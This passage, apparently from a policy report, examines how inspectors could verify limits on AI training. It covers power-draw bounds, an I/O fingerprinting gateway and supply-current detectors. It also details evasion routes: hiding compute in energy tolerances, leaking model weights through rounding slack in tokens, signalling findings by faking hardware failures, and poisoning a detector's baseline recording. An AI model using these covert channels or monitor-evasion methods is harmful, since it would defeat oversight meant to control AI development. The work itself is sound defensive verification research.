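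Better meters would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing an operator could fit within a plausible power reading. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), largely because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. A hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51 picojoules. An operator could choose numbers that needed the least energy for the declared work, while the verifier had to allow for numbers that needed the most. The difference of 1.09 picojoules would be enough for about two hidden operations for each declared one.

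The hidden work also has to fit into the chip's spare time. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity and hidden 8-bit work, which runs twice as fast, uses the other 58%. The hidden operations then come to 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. A real operator might not reach this upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity without using extra energy. Under the strictest conditions they considered, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s over 90 days, there would be room for about 45,000 experiments of 10²¹ operations each.

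A verifier might do better to look for the results of small experiments. Many ideas that work in a small test fail in a larger one, so researchers eventually need a large cluster to learn which ones are worth using. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. A secret laboratory with eight chips might find a better method, but its government could not use it at a monitored site without risking getting caught. The review would not work if the state also had a large hidden data center, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying such a ban.

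### A gateway on every data cable

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that an operator would struggle to get the results of undeclared work out. Their gateway would sit on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world. An outgoing message would go through these steps:

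1. The gateway replaces the parts of the message's addressing information that a sender could use as a code, such as port numbers, with random values.
2. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't signal through their timing.
3. It computes a hash of the content and sends the hash to the verifier. The operator keeps the content.
4. Later, the verifier chooses hashes at random. The operator sends the matching content to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the same hash.

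As in the daily matching procedure, the operator commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check. But rival states would struggle to agree on a processor for this job, because it is very hard to prove that a chip has no hidden functions. The gateway is designed to work without a processor that both sides trust. It uses passive optical splitters, simple components that copy the light in one fibre into another. These let the operator confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and let the verifier confirm that the gateway has cleaned the messages correctly. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two to produce the random values.

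The design assumes that inspectors guard the site well enough to rule out any other connection, including radio signals and signals sent along power lines. It also assumes that the operator stores all its traffic. For 100,000 accelerators serving customers, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the stored traffic would take up at most 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

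The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Rounding can vary slightly between runs, so the secure facility has to tolerate small differences when it reruns the work. An operator could exploit this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 accelerators at full output, the leak would be about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable computation would stop most of this leak, and DeepSeek has published software for it.

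Research findings take up far less space than a model. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator could send about 1,000 bits a day by disguising deliberate interruptions as hardware failures and choosing where each answer breaks off. That is roughly 125 characters, enough to report which of two training methods worked better. An automated research program might not need to send anything, because its agents could read the results and plan the next experiment inside the cluster. The verifier would have a better chance of detecting the research later, if the operator used the findings to improve a model and then served it to customers under the old model's name. Rerunning the requests on the declared model would give different answers from the ones customers received.

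### Checking declared work from a chip's supply current

An inspector could also infer what a chip is doing from measurements taken outside it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training, inference and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp had built their classifier to recognize training, whereas Kimpson fitted a detector only to the permitted work, idling and inference, and had it flag anything different.

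The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though less than half an hour of that work was inference.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which the inspector has to make on the operator's own chip. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector learns to treat training as permitted. In one test, 18 samples (90 seconds) of training were enough to stop it from detecting training under the hardest disguise, and it produced no warning of the failure. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recording being made and then test the detector with training they had started themselves.

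The test used a single chip and a small model, and the disguises were not tailored to the detector. Like attestation, the method is better suited to serving customers than to research. On a research cluster, the detector might raise alarms constantly, even if every experiment was allowed.

### What the devices would cost

A gateway or a current probe makes a record no matter who owns the cluster, so it could work at Meta's own sites as well as at Abilene. The verifier would also depend much less on the honesty of companies that a rival state can direct, but it would still need that state's permission to install the devices and visit them.

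| Source of the record | Readiness in late 2026 | Likely cost | Could it work at a developer-owned cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | In everyday use | Low, since providers already keep them for billing | No, because no separate provider exists |
| Gateway | A design; nobody has tested the full system | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration, plus storage | Yes |
| Supply-current probe | Tested on one chip | Up to one probe per chip, plus inspectors' time | Yes |
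| Secure AI chips | Partly available, but probably breakable | About $120 billion to replace four million H100s | Yes |

The $120 billion figure comes from Baker and colleagues, who assumed $30,000 per chip. They prefer separate devices partly because a verifier could add them to existing machines. One sensor for every data-center chip would still require making and installing millions of sensors. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise, and small experiments would be even easier to hide.

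The operator's government would also worry that a foreign device inside a data center could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published designs, and that inspectors read the devices on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

Providers' logs need none of this preparation, so governments could begin preserving them before agreeing on a treaty. Providers could deposit a hash of each day's log with a neutral body now and keep the log itself. A foreign verifier who arrived years later could ask to see the logs for selected days. A state might have falsified the logs from the start, but it would have had to decide what to hide before it knew what the treaty would forbid.
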